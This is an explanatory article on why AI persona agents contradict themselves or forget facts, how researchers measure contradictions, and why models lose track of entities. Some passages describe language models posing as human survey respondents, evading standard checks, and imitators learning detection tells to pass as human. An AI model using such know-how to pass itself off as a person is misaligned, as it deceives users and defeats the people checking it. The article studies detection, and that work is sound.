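# Persona and Memory Inconsistency as a Sign of AI Agents

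## What are persona and memory inconsistencies, and why might they reveal an AI agent?

Persona and memory inconsistencies occur when an AI agent contradicts something it wrote earlier, forgets a fact that its conversation partner supplied, mixes up two people, or drops the character that its operator gave it. Here, an AI agent means a language agent, a program built on a large language model that converses or acts over many steps on someone's behalf. Most of these agents have a persona, the identity that the operator wants them to present, such as a name, an age, a job, a history and a manner of speaking. Researchers use persona agents as stand-ins for human participants in medical training, social science and product design, as Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) describe in *PICon*. Other people deal with such agents without knowing it. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) warn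 of language models that pose as human respondents in online surveys and get past the usual checks.

Persona and memory inconsistencies matter to anyone who relies on an agent. For example, a simulated patient who denies having any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin is of little use for training doctors. These inconsistencies may also help someone work out whether a person or a program is behind an account. They could serve as a tell, which is an observable feature that is more common in AI agents than in people, or the reverse, and so is evidence of which one is speaking. Whether this works depends on why the inconsistencies happen, which depends on how a language model produces text.

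### How a language model produces a reply

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. A program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same input can lead to different replies.

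A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the reply the model is writing must all fit in it. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the maximum as one million tokens and compares the window to working memory. It also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

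The model keeps nothing of the conversation between replies. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who builds directly on Claude normally sends the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each request to its models as independent and stateless. Both companies can now store the thread on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but in OpenAI's version the earlier text still counts as input to each new reply, and OpenAI charges for it again. Anthropic also lets developers write earlier turns under the model's name. The model will continue from an invented past much as it would from a real one, since it receives both only as text.

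Calling a model "stateless" means only that its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three places where information can be held. The weights hold a compressed and imperfect version of the training data. The context holds the current conversation. Storage outside the model, such as logs, profiles and databases, holds whatever the product's designers choose to save. A chat product can still keep a great deal about its users in outside storage and copy parts of it into the context when they seem relevant.

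### Personas and memory systems

An operator gives a model a character by describing it in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation where the other party does not see it. Anthropic has advised developers to spell out the character's personality, background and quirks, though its *Prompting best practices* notes that even a single sentence setting a role affects behavior and tone.

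Even a long description covers very little of a life. A prompt that makes the character a 41-year-old carpenter probably leaves out his first school and his dentist's name, so when somebody asks, the model generates an answer that fits the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the agent to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. The conversation becomes part of the description and can extend or overwrite the character. Each persona also competes with the model's default character. Lin explains that after the initial training, developers adjust the weights to favor replies that human raters judge helpful, harmless or honest. This produces a polite assistant, which is the character an agent tends to present when nothing in its context calls for another.

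A memory system is software that stores notes from past conversations and puts selected ones back into the context window. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of such systems, reduce the arrangement to one line:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

M is the store of notes, and oₜ is what the agent has just received, such as a new message. The software searches M for entries relevant to the message and retrieves a small selection, mₜ. The model, π, then produces the next action, aₜ, such as a reply, from the standing instructions I (which include the persona), the new message and the selection. A note that the search misses doesn't affect the reply, even if it is important.

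Developers accept that risk because the alternatives also have limits. *CALMem* (2026), which proposes one such system, points out that even a two-million-token window holds nothing from yesterday's session, and that sending millions of tokens every turn costs far more than retrieving about 750 relevant ones. When a conversation outgrows the window, software commonly summarizes the older turns and discards the originals, a step called compaction. OpenAI has compared ChatGPT's early saved-notes feature to talking with someone who jotted down a few things and forgot the rest. The notes also went out of date, so a reminder about a July trip would be wrong by August. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats outside the saved list.

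### The kinds of failure

Suppose an operator runs an account under the name Daniel. The persona prompt describes Daniel as a divorced 41-year-old carpenter in Halifax who has a daughter named Ellie and writes short, dry messages. A woman named Ruth chats with the account most evenings for two weeks.

On the first evening Daniel writes that he has never left Canada. An hour later Ruth mentions tiled houses, and he recalls a summer in Lisbon. This is a contradiction, a statement that cannot be true together with what the same speaker said before. Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are compared. Kim and colleagues put agents through long chains of linked questions. One agent gave its spouse's full name, then reported that this person had died in October 2004, and then dated the marriage certificate June 2018. Any two of those statements could be true, but not all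 three.

The next evening Ruth asks how work is going, and Daniel complains about marking essays, which conflicts with his assigned persona as a carpenter. Ruth doesn't notice because Daniel has never told her his trade. At this point, only the operator, who wrote the prompt, could catch the mistake.

Ruth has a brother, Mark, who is allergic to nuts, and a neighbor, Owen, who keeps greyhounds. Daniel asks how Mark's dogs are. This is a failure of entity tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of which people and things have come up and what has happened to them. Daniel has kept every fact but attached one to the wrong man. Memory systems can make the same error. One test in *MemFail* (2026) uses an essay full of unusual details about one named person and includes questions about someone the essay never mentions, to check whether the system applies the first person's habits to the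 second.

In the second week the software opens a new session, and Daniel, who has lost all memory of the earlier one, asks Ruth whether she has any brothers or sisters. When she asks again what year he was born, he says 1979 instead of 1985. Giving the same answer when a question is repeated is called retest consistency, and it can fail badly even within one conversation. Kim and colleagues saw a birth year change from 1999 to 1944 while the first answer was still in the context window.

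By the last evening, Daniel is writing paragraphs instead of one-liners. He thanks Ruth for sharing, sets out her options in a numbered list and offers further help. He has said nothing false, but he hardly sounds like a dry carpenter anymore. Persona drift is this gradual movement away from the assigned persona as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic's older guide *Keep Claude in character* acknowledged that Claude might slip out of character, particularly over long conversations.

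These lapses have different causes, though they may all look like absent-mindedness to Ruth. Daniel forgot her brother because no text about him reached the new session. In Kim and colleagues' test, the birth year changed even though the model could still read its earlier answer. Better storage and retrieval can fix the first kind of failure, but the second requires a model that makes better use of what is already in its context window.

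Kim and colleagues do not count apparent conflicts of taste and temperament as inconsistencies, since real people can be outgoing and still prefer to stay at home. They count false claims about the world separately, such as claiming to have taken a degree course that the named university does not offer.

### Why inconsistency might give an agent away

When a woman is asked where she went to school, she reports something that happened, and the facts behind her answer will be the same next month. An AI agent has no such past. It rebuilds its identity from text for every reply, and when that text lacks a detail, it invents a plausible one. The invented detail constrains later replies only if it is in the model's context window and the model takes it into account. Longer and more detailed questioning therefore produces more inventions, and more chances for two of them to contradict each other.

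Kim and colleagues borrowed their method from a 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. The report described how interrogators could expose a false identity by asking connected questions about the details of a suspect's life, confronting the suspect with facts from other sources, and asking for the same story repeatedly.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this problem with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, an agent instead generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the questioner can regenerate the final reply, in which the agent reveals the object, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

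A fault in a working agent shows how much an agent's identity can depend on the text in its context window. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated "Paul", a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that one day answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. The software had supplied the persona text only when a session opened, so later turns included the conversation history but not the persona. Fraile Navarro recreated the situation, with automated status checks preceding a human message, and 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one of the ways he was scoring. When the software re-sent the persona text every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. Even without that text, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions where it had already had a persona-rich conversation with a human. The study covers one model and one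 software setup, but both results are consistent with the character holding as long as enough of the text in the window supports it.

The argument is weaker than it first appears because the suspects in the CIA report were human. Like an agent, a person with a cover story invents details and then has to stick to them, so an inconsistency may expose a made-up identity without showing that a machine made it up. Honest people make mistakes too, as some of the 63 people questioned by Kim and colleagues did. An agent can also keep notes on what it has invented. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an agent can easily overcome their twenty-questions problem by recording its object in a monologue that the player cannot see.

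### What a lasting tell requires

An inconsistency can be a lasting sign of an AI agent only if it differs between agents and people, outsiders can observe it, and it persists despite improvements in agents and deliberate imitation.

Agents and people will almost always differ only in how often they are inconsistent. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that even a perfect detector must sometimes be wrong when a person and a machine could both have produced the same words, and that how much one contradiction proves depends on how often each group produces it and how common agents are. Agents also need not be the less consistent group. Dgani and colleagues put eleven questions from research on cognitive biases to 914 people and a dozen language models. One question mentions a randomly drawn number, 65, and then asks what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. Another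 asks how many committees of two a group of ten can form. A standard classifier trained on the answers separated people from models with an average score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants did not have to answer correctly to be classified as human, only as people typically do. By the same reasoning, an agent might stand out because it remembers better than people usually do.

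Inconsistencies can be hard to observe because an outsider has only the transcript. Ruth could not have known that the essays contradicted Daniel's prompt. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-contradictions that anyone can see from a hidden goal that shifts while the answers stay coherent, which an ordinary reader could not detect. Software may also remove the evidence before a message is delivered. Of the 37 replies from failed sessions that Fraile Navarro examined, the delivery system in use at the time would have silently dropped 9 and stripped a revealing status code from 19 more. An observer who can talk to the account is better off than one who can only read it because, as Schnell points out, an interrogator can choose each question in light of the last answer.

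Many promising tells will fail the third condition, survival. Early in 2024 commentators identified "delve" as a word that ChatGPT overused, and Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that its frequency in academic abstracts fell markedly soon afterwards. They suspect that authors had begun selecting or editing the model's output. Ordinary software maintenance can also remove a tell. Three months after Paul's lapse, other users reported the same fault, and the developers of the underlying software made it re-send the persona on every turn by default.

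Deliberate imitation is a more serious threat, since an imitator can study what it has to copy. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof of how much this can matter, using an agent that recognizes its copies by asking for a password they all hold. An imitator that has never met a copy fails, but one that can question a copy beforehand learns the password and passes perfectly. Imitators could likewise learn to reproduce a published tell. Dgani and colleagues partly tested for this. They scored each model with a classifier trained without that model's answers, and they included a system that another researcher had built to impersonate survey respondents, which the classifier still detected with a score of 0.983. However, that system was designed for surveys in general, and an imitator built for these eleven questions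 would be a harder test.

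## How have researchers measured contradiction in dialogue systems?

To use contradictions as evidence about a speaker, researchers first have to count them, which is difficult. They began by listing embarrassing examples and collecting ratings from paid raters. They then trained programs to compare pairs of sentences, and more recently they have asked language models to judge whether whole conversations contain contradictions.

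### Early chatbots and human ratings

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) listed replies from a chatbot they had trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, depending on how they worded the question, and its age as 16 and then 18. The model picked the most likely reply to each question, in effect a consensus of everyone in its training data, and nothing kept its replies to different questions consistent.

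To make answers more consistent, Li and colleagues learned a vector for each Twitter user, a list of numbers that captures how that person tends to write, and fed it to the model with every word. To test this, they wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in, and collected 20 pairs of answers to each. Five judges compared the new model's answers with the old model's and chose the more consistent. Excluding ties, the new model won 56.7% of cases, though judges rated it clearly better in only 6.1%, against 1.6% for the old model. Li and colleagues point out that the old model was a strong competitor because bland answers are safe. For example, a chatbot that says it isn't pregnant will rarely contradict itself, whichever user it is imitating.

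The test could show which of two models was more consistent, but not how often either one contradicted itself. The judges also had no record of who the speaker was meant to be. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) supplied such a record with a dataset called Persona-Chat. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a persona and trying to get to know the other. Their 10,907 conversations contain 162,064 messages.

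The main task was to pick the real next message from 20 candidates, 19 of which came from other conversations. The best model succeeded 51% of the time when it had the speaker's persona and 35% when it did not. Zhang and colleagues also asked workers to reword the personas so that they shared few words with the originals. With a reworded persona, the same model succeeded 35% of the time, so it had probably relied on matching words.

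Picking the next message is a poor test of consistency, since a model can choose wrongly without contradicting anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore had workers chat with the models and rate their consistency from 1 to 5. People scored 4.36, and the two models with personas scored 3.14 and 3.44. The same kinds of model without personas scored 2.98 and 3.36. These differences are too small to mean much, because the ratings for each model typically varied by more than a point. A single rating for a conversation also doesn't show which message was inconsistent.

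### Comparing two sentences at a time

Natural language inference, a method from another branch of language research, could locate the contradictory message. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. The premise "I have a dog" entails "I have a pet", because the second must be true if the first is. It contradicts "I have no pets" and is neutral towards "I live in Halifax", which could be true or false. An inference classifier is a program that assigns one of these three labels to a pair of sentences, with a degree of confidence.

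Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied natural language inference to chatbots by comparing each reply with each sentence of the persona. They also counted two statements as contradictory if one person would be unlikely to say both, even if both could be true, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor".

Training such a classifier takes many labeled pairs. Workers reduced each persona sentence to a short formula, such as (I, have pet, dog), and software matched messages to the formulas. A pair of sentences with the same formula counted as entailment. To find contradictions, Welleck and colleagues paired sentences whose formulas conflicted, such as "like" and "dislike" or "short" and "tall", or they changed a number, so that three sisters became four. This gave 310,110 training pairs. The best classifier labeled 92% of a human-checked test set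 correctly. Another classifier, trained on sentences from image captions, labeled 47% correctly, so what it had learned about inference did not transfer easily to small talk.

Welleck and colleagues then used the classifier to re-rank a chatbot's candidate replies before it sent one:

s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

Here sᵢ is the chatbot's original score for candidate i, and s₁ and sₖ are the scores of its first and kth choices. The term cᵢ is the classifier's confidence that the candidate contradicts the persona, or zero if it detects no contradiction. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and Welleck and colleagues set λ to 1 and k to 10. If the first choice scores 0.9 and the tenth 0.4, and the classifier's confidence that the first contradicts the persona is 1, the first choice's score drops to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the same as the tenth's.

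Re-ranking reduced the share of first choices that contradicted the persona from 32.5% to 8.96% on a test set about what the character has, such as a pet. Each set of candidate replies in that test included ten contradictory ones. In live conversations, where workers marked the contradictions, the share of contradictory messages fell less sharply, from 25% to 16%. The re-ranking did not compare candidates with the chatbot's earlier messages, so a detail the chatbot invented could still change from one reply to the next.

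### Contradictions in real conversations

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected contradictions that arise within a conversation. They showed workers part of an existing conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had written earlier. In one example, a speaker hopes that a group of old friends will stay in touch, and later advises forgetting about them. The dataset, DECODE, has 17,713 of these conversations and an equal number without contradictions. For 4,121 of the contradictory conversations, three more people verified the contradiction.

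Nie and colleagues compared two classifiers. One read the whole conversation as a single text. The other paired the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and took the highest contradiction score. The whole-text classifier was more accurate on conversations written by workers (96.9% against 93.2%) but much less accurate on conversations between people and actual chatbots (70.0% against 84.7%), apparently because it had learned what a contradicting message tends to sound like. When Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, it still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of cases.

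Half the conversations in these tests contained a contradiction, far more than in ordinary use. Of the 8,933 messages that chatbots had written in their conversations with people, only 381 were contradictions. When Nie and colleagues ran the better classifier on all of these messages, it caught 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were real ones. It therefore found about 283 contradictions and raised about 900 false alarms. Its scores were poor evidence about any single message, but averages over many messages were still useful for comparing chatbots, and correlated at 0.81 with the contradiction rates that people found.

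The classifier also became a less reliable measure once it had helped choose the replies. Nie and colleagues used it to re-rank replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot made by Facebook. Under one setting, the contradiction rate fell from 29.0% to 1.1% according to the classifier, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% according to human judges. The contradictions that remained were mostly ones the classifier failed to detect. Researchers still train dialogue systems on Dialogue NLI and DECODE, as *MoCoRP* (2025) describes, so an agent that does well on them may fail to detect the same kinds of contradiction.

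### What pairs of sentences miss

The classifier sometimes misjudges even a single pair of sentences. In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) found that a widely used one accepted "They are called winter" as following from "My cats are called snow and winter". It correctly rejected "they are called snow and puffy", but labelled it neutral when the speaker added "I love them a lot."

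Other contradictions do not exist in any pair. Suppose that Daniel, the invented carpenter, sends Ruth these messages on different evenings:

1. Ellie was born the year I turned thirty.
2. I'm 41.
3. Ellie has just turned fifteen.

Any two of the messages can be true together, but all three cannot. The first and second make Ellie about eleven, the first and third make Daniel about 45, and the second and third make him a father at about 26. When the third message arrives, a classifier like Nie and colleagues' compares it with the first and then with the second. If the contradiction scores are 0.03 and 0.06, the higher score is well below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier does not flag the message.

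Welleck and colleagues acknowledged this limit and excluded relations that take more than two sentences to express. Checking larger groups is difficult because it requires many more comparisons, and each one can produce a false alarm. Thirty-three messages from one speaker contain 528 pairs but 5,456 groups of three. Kim and colleagues drew out contradictions that involve more than two statements by asking persona agents chained questions.

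Lotfi and colleagues instead asked the chatbot about facts already in the conversation and checked its answers. Their scoring combined rules for yes-or-no answers, a keyword search and an inference classifier. On 1,000 answers that people had also scored, its average squared error against the human scores was 0.047, compared with 0.220 for the better of two classifiers working alone. A small chatbot scored 0.86 on open questions about its persona sentences but only 0.35 on open questions about things said in the conversation, although the fact had come up at most two turns earlier. The method requires someone who can question the chatbot and knows the right answers, so it can't be used on existing transcripts.

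All of these tests also used short conversations, with about 15 messages each in Persona-Chat. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) had workers resume Persona-Chat conversations as if hours or days had passed, for up to five sessions and about 66 messages in total. Conversations in the resulting dataset, Multi-Session Chat, averaged 1,614 tokens, while leading chatbots at the time could read 128 tokens.

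Xu and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the next message and how much people enjoyed talking to it. A chatbot that stored summaries of earlier sessions referred to its partner's earlier topics in 33.8% of its messages and received an overall rating of 3.65 out of 5, compared with 14.5% and 3.14 for BlenderBot. They did not count contradictions, so their measures could miss a chatbot that remembered to ask about a partner's sister but got her name wrong. The dataset also doesn't show how well people remember one another over a week, because no real time passed between sessions, the workers had summaries to read, and a different worker could take over a role. Later benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly test models on questions with known answers about a long conversation.

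### Language models as judges

Large language models made a simpler method possible. A researcher can give a model the whole conversation and ask whether the last message contradicts anything the speaker wrote earlier. This requires no specially trained classifier, and the model can in principle combine three statements as easily as two. Researchers usually check the model's accuracy by comparing its labels with human labels for the same messages.

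Human labels of contradiction are also uncertain. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) had eight chatbots answer follow-up questions about something they had supposedly said, since such questions tend to provoke contradictions. Three workers checked each reply, and at least two of them judged 10,503 replies contradictory. The workers agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.41 and 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

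Workers agreed less often on contradictions produced by chatbots than on those in DECODE, which people had written on purpose. When at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78.4% of the human-written cases and 30.4% of the chatbot cases. In one example, a speaker who has just had a promising interview says it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview", which is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview.

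Sato and colleagues also found chatbots contradicting themselves within a single message. One reply said the speaker had been to a place before, but also that the speaker had never visited the country it was in. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 8% of a sample of contradictory replies contained this kind of contradiction, while none of 200 human-written contradictions did. Such contradictions seem to be a promising sign of AI, but the comparison doesn't measure how often people make them by accident, because the people had been asked to contradict an earlier message.

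A model judge cannot be expected to match labels this uncertain perfectly, so researchers compare how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) did this for a judge that decided whether an explanation resolves an apparent contradiction. The judge agreed with one annotator 77% of the time (kappa 0.39) and with the other 72% (kappa 0.37), which is about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a study of conversation quality in general, all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the model judge did best where they agreed most. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many ambiguous cases the researchers kept in the test.

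### How well detection works now

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 500 conversations from Sato and colleagues, half of which ended in a contradiction. The judges read each conversation in full.

| Judge | Contradictions caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
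| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 51.9% |

GPT-5 performed best by a wide margin. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were usually right when they flagged a contradiction, but they missed many. Llama, the weakest model, caught nearly all the contradictions only because it flagged almost every message.

Lewis and colleagues also tried splitting each message into separate claims and checking them against a list of earlier claims, without the conversation itself. GPT-5 then caught only 15.2% of the contradictions. For example, a claim that the speaker's brother lives out of town does not contradict a claim that the speaker's brother lives in the city, because the speaker could have two brothers. Only the conversation makes clear that there is one. Adding the full conversation back raised GPT-5 to 86.4%. The list still helped weaker models. DeepSeek caught 61.2% with both the conversation and the list, but 33.6% with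 the conversation alone.

Even GPT-5's result is less impressive than it looks, because contradictions are rarer in ordinary conversation than in the test. Its figures imply about 20 false alarms in 250 consistent conversations, or 8%. If the same error rates applied to the 8,933 chatbot messages that Nie and colleagues checked, GPT-5 would find about 331 of the 381 contradictions and raise about 680 false alarms, so only a third of its alarms would be correct. The share is probably higher, since Sato and colleagues chose conversations likely to cause trouble and ordinary small talk should produce fewer false alarms, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Still, a person should check the transcript before relying on a single alarm from an automatic judge.

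In long conversations the judge also has to find the earlier statement. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) tested whether software could tell that a draft message contradicted the record of a conversation several hundred turns long. The 161 test items included drafts that only looked contradictory, for example because the writer acknowledged a change of mind. Systems that searched the record for relevant passages and passed them to a language model caught 76% to 97% of the contradictions, but they wrongly flagged 16% to 43% of the look-alikes. The system sold by Panda's own company, MindTwin, wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless drafts but caught only 42% of the contradictions. The language models caught every contradiction when they were given the exact passage that the draft contradicted, and some nearly solved the task when given the entire transcript. Much of the difficulty with long conversations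 is therefore in finding the earlier statement rather than in recognizing the contradiction.

Model judges can also be too lenient. Panda cites an audit in which a judge that many developers use to mark answers to LoCoMo's questions accepted 62.8% of the answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. The reference answers also had errors serious enough to affect the scores in 99 of 1,540 cases. The judge had an answer key, which ought to make its task easier than finding a contradiction unaided.

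At least some models still struggle to detect contradictions spread over many statements. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, long chains of premises to reason through, some of which contained a conflict. Five models trained to follow instructions never detected the conflict, even though many models in the study handled long, consistent chains well. The five seem to have completed the chains as if they were consistent. Models trained to reason step by step did better, but none reached the study's 95% threshold. The study used logic puzzles rather than conversations, and its models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But a judge needs the same skill to notice that Daniel's age, his daughter's age and the year of her birth cannot all be right.

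## Why do language models lose track of entities and facts in a conversation?

A model can get a conversation wrong even when the whole conversation is still in its context window. Daniel made this kind of mistake when he asked about Mark's dogs, since he had Ruth's messages about both men. Researchers study such mistakes separately from the loss of information between sessions, using short texts with known answers and longer conversations that give the model a task one piece at a time.

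### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested entity tracking with a puzzle. The model reads what seven boxes contain, followed by up to twelve operations that put an object into a box, take one out or move one to another box. It then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains the". Here is a smaller version with three boxes and five moves:

| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
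|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key, map | cup | coin |
| Move the cup from Box 2 to Box 1 | key, map, cup | empty | coin |
| Move the map from Box 1 to Box 3 | key, cup | empty | coin, map |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | cup | key | coin, map |
| Move the cup from Box 1 to Box 3 | empty | key | coin, map, cup |
| Move the coin from Box 3 to Box 2 | empty | key, coin | map, cup |

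The model's input contains only the opening description and the moves, not the final contents of any box. The text mentions Box 1 alongside the key, the map and the cup, but Box 1 ends up empty. To work out what is in Box 2, a reader has to combine the third and fifth moves and notice that the first move took the cup out.

Kim and Schuster chose the objects at random so that a model couldn't rely on common pairings, as it might with eggs and a bowl. They also broke down the results by how many operations had affected each box, because a model can answer for an untouched box by copying the opening description. An earlier study had reported that a classifier could recover 75–76% of the contents of a row of beakers from a model's internal activity. Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6% of that study's cases, the beaker ended either as it began or empty. The classifier was right in only 3.1% of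 the remaining cases.

### Which models can do it

In a 2023 test, language models read a description of what some boxes contained, followed by operations that changed the contents, and then had to list what was in a box. Only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently did better than guessing among the objects that the text had mentioned with that box. After seven operations on the same box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. Google's Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the opening description.

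OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on code as well as ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suspected that the code made the difference, since programs are full of variables whose values change. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this by comparing open-weight models with versions trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, while extra training on mathematics hardly helped. An older Llama model with 7 billion parameters correctly gave the contents of 98% of unchanged boxes but only 4% of changed ones, so it was doing little more than copying. Even the best model in the study was correct for only 64.9% of changed boxes.

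Larger models have since become much better at tracking objects in short texts. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked models and 48 people where one object ended up. When people had to write the answer, they were right 87.2% of the time for one object in one place, but only 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters, were almost always right at every level of difficulty, and a model with only 410 million parameters matched the people.

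The people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, so careful readers would probably do better. Naming one object's location is also easier than listing everything in a box. Even so, on a short passage, a hurried person is likely to make more mistakes than a large model.

### How a model finds the latest state

A language model may answer a question about a conversation correctly without keeping a running list of the entities and facts in it. When the model processes a token, a mechanism called attention lets it draw information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. Many units called attention heads do this at once, and some specialize.

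Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced the heads that CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, uses to answer box questions. Four groups of heads work in sequence:

1. Where the text first mentions a box, heads link the box to the position of its object in the order of the text, such as the third object mentioned.
2. When the question repeats the box's number, other heads look back to the earlier mention and fetch that position.
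3. A further group carries the position to the last token before the answer.
4. The final group uses the position to find the object and makes its name more probable as the next word.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the heads pass on a position rather than a name. They ran the model on a passage with the objects in a different order and copied the signal from that run into the original one. The model then named the object at the copied position. In another model, with 7 billion parameters, the final step alone involves 40 heads, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists from earlier work.

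Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model updates an inventory as it reads. They trained simple classifiers to recover the contents of the boxes from the model's internal activity just before it answered. Classifiers that had to locate an object among all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned. Classifiers that only had to decide whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model therefore seems to work out a box's contents when asked about it, by gathering all the relevant sentences at once.

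This shortcut causes predictable errors. When an object leaves a box, the model marks the object as removed, but the mark that affects its answer is not tied to a particular box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 test passages for each of three situations in which such a mark should mislead the model, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
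|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one box loses it | 56% | 27% |
| An object leaves one box and later goes into another | 62% | 1% |

The highest rates come from an instruction that makes no sense and might confuse a person too, so the second situation is a fairer test. If Ruth writes that Mark has sold his car and Owen has kept his, an agent with this fault may conclude that Owen has no car either. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark, the missing object returned in 59–74% of the failures in the first two situations.

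The larger model made fewer of these errors, and almost none when an object left and came back. Both models also had to answer immediately, without first reasoning step by step. Tang and colleagues suggest that such reasoning helps because it breaks a long passage into shorter stretches, over which the marks fade less.

### Position and outdated facts

A fact's position in a long text affects whether a model uses it. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, lists several known causes of failure in long conversations, including distraction by irrelevant text, a usable context shorter than the advertised one, and the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information in the middle of a long input less than information at either end. The heads that Tang and colleagues studied may partly explain this effect, since the link between an object and its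 place in the order is strongest near the beginning and end of the text.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

An outdated fact is an especially confusing distractor because it closely resembles the correct one. *TPBench* (2026) includes questions about details that a user changed during a conversation. With the whole conversation available, the model gave the old value in 9.4% of answers on one set of conversations and 6.2% on another. When the message containing the change was deleted, those figures rose to 23.4% and 28.6%. The model almost never answered that it did not know, so a reader would have no warning that the update was missing.

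Options that a user has turned down can also reappear in a model's replies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined tasks that ten models solved in their original form but failed after the user had discussed a change. When the user had considered an alternative and rejected it, the rejected value appeared in 59.6% of the wrong answers. When the user had replaced a requirement, the old one appeared in 31.0%. The checks also covered explanations and code comments, so some replies may have mentioned these values without using them.

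### Receiving a task in pieces

People seldom give all the relevant facts at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how models perform when they receive a task gradually. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

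In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may answer three hours. Once told, it has to abandon that calculation, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, and the right answer is five hours.

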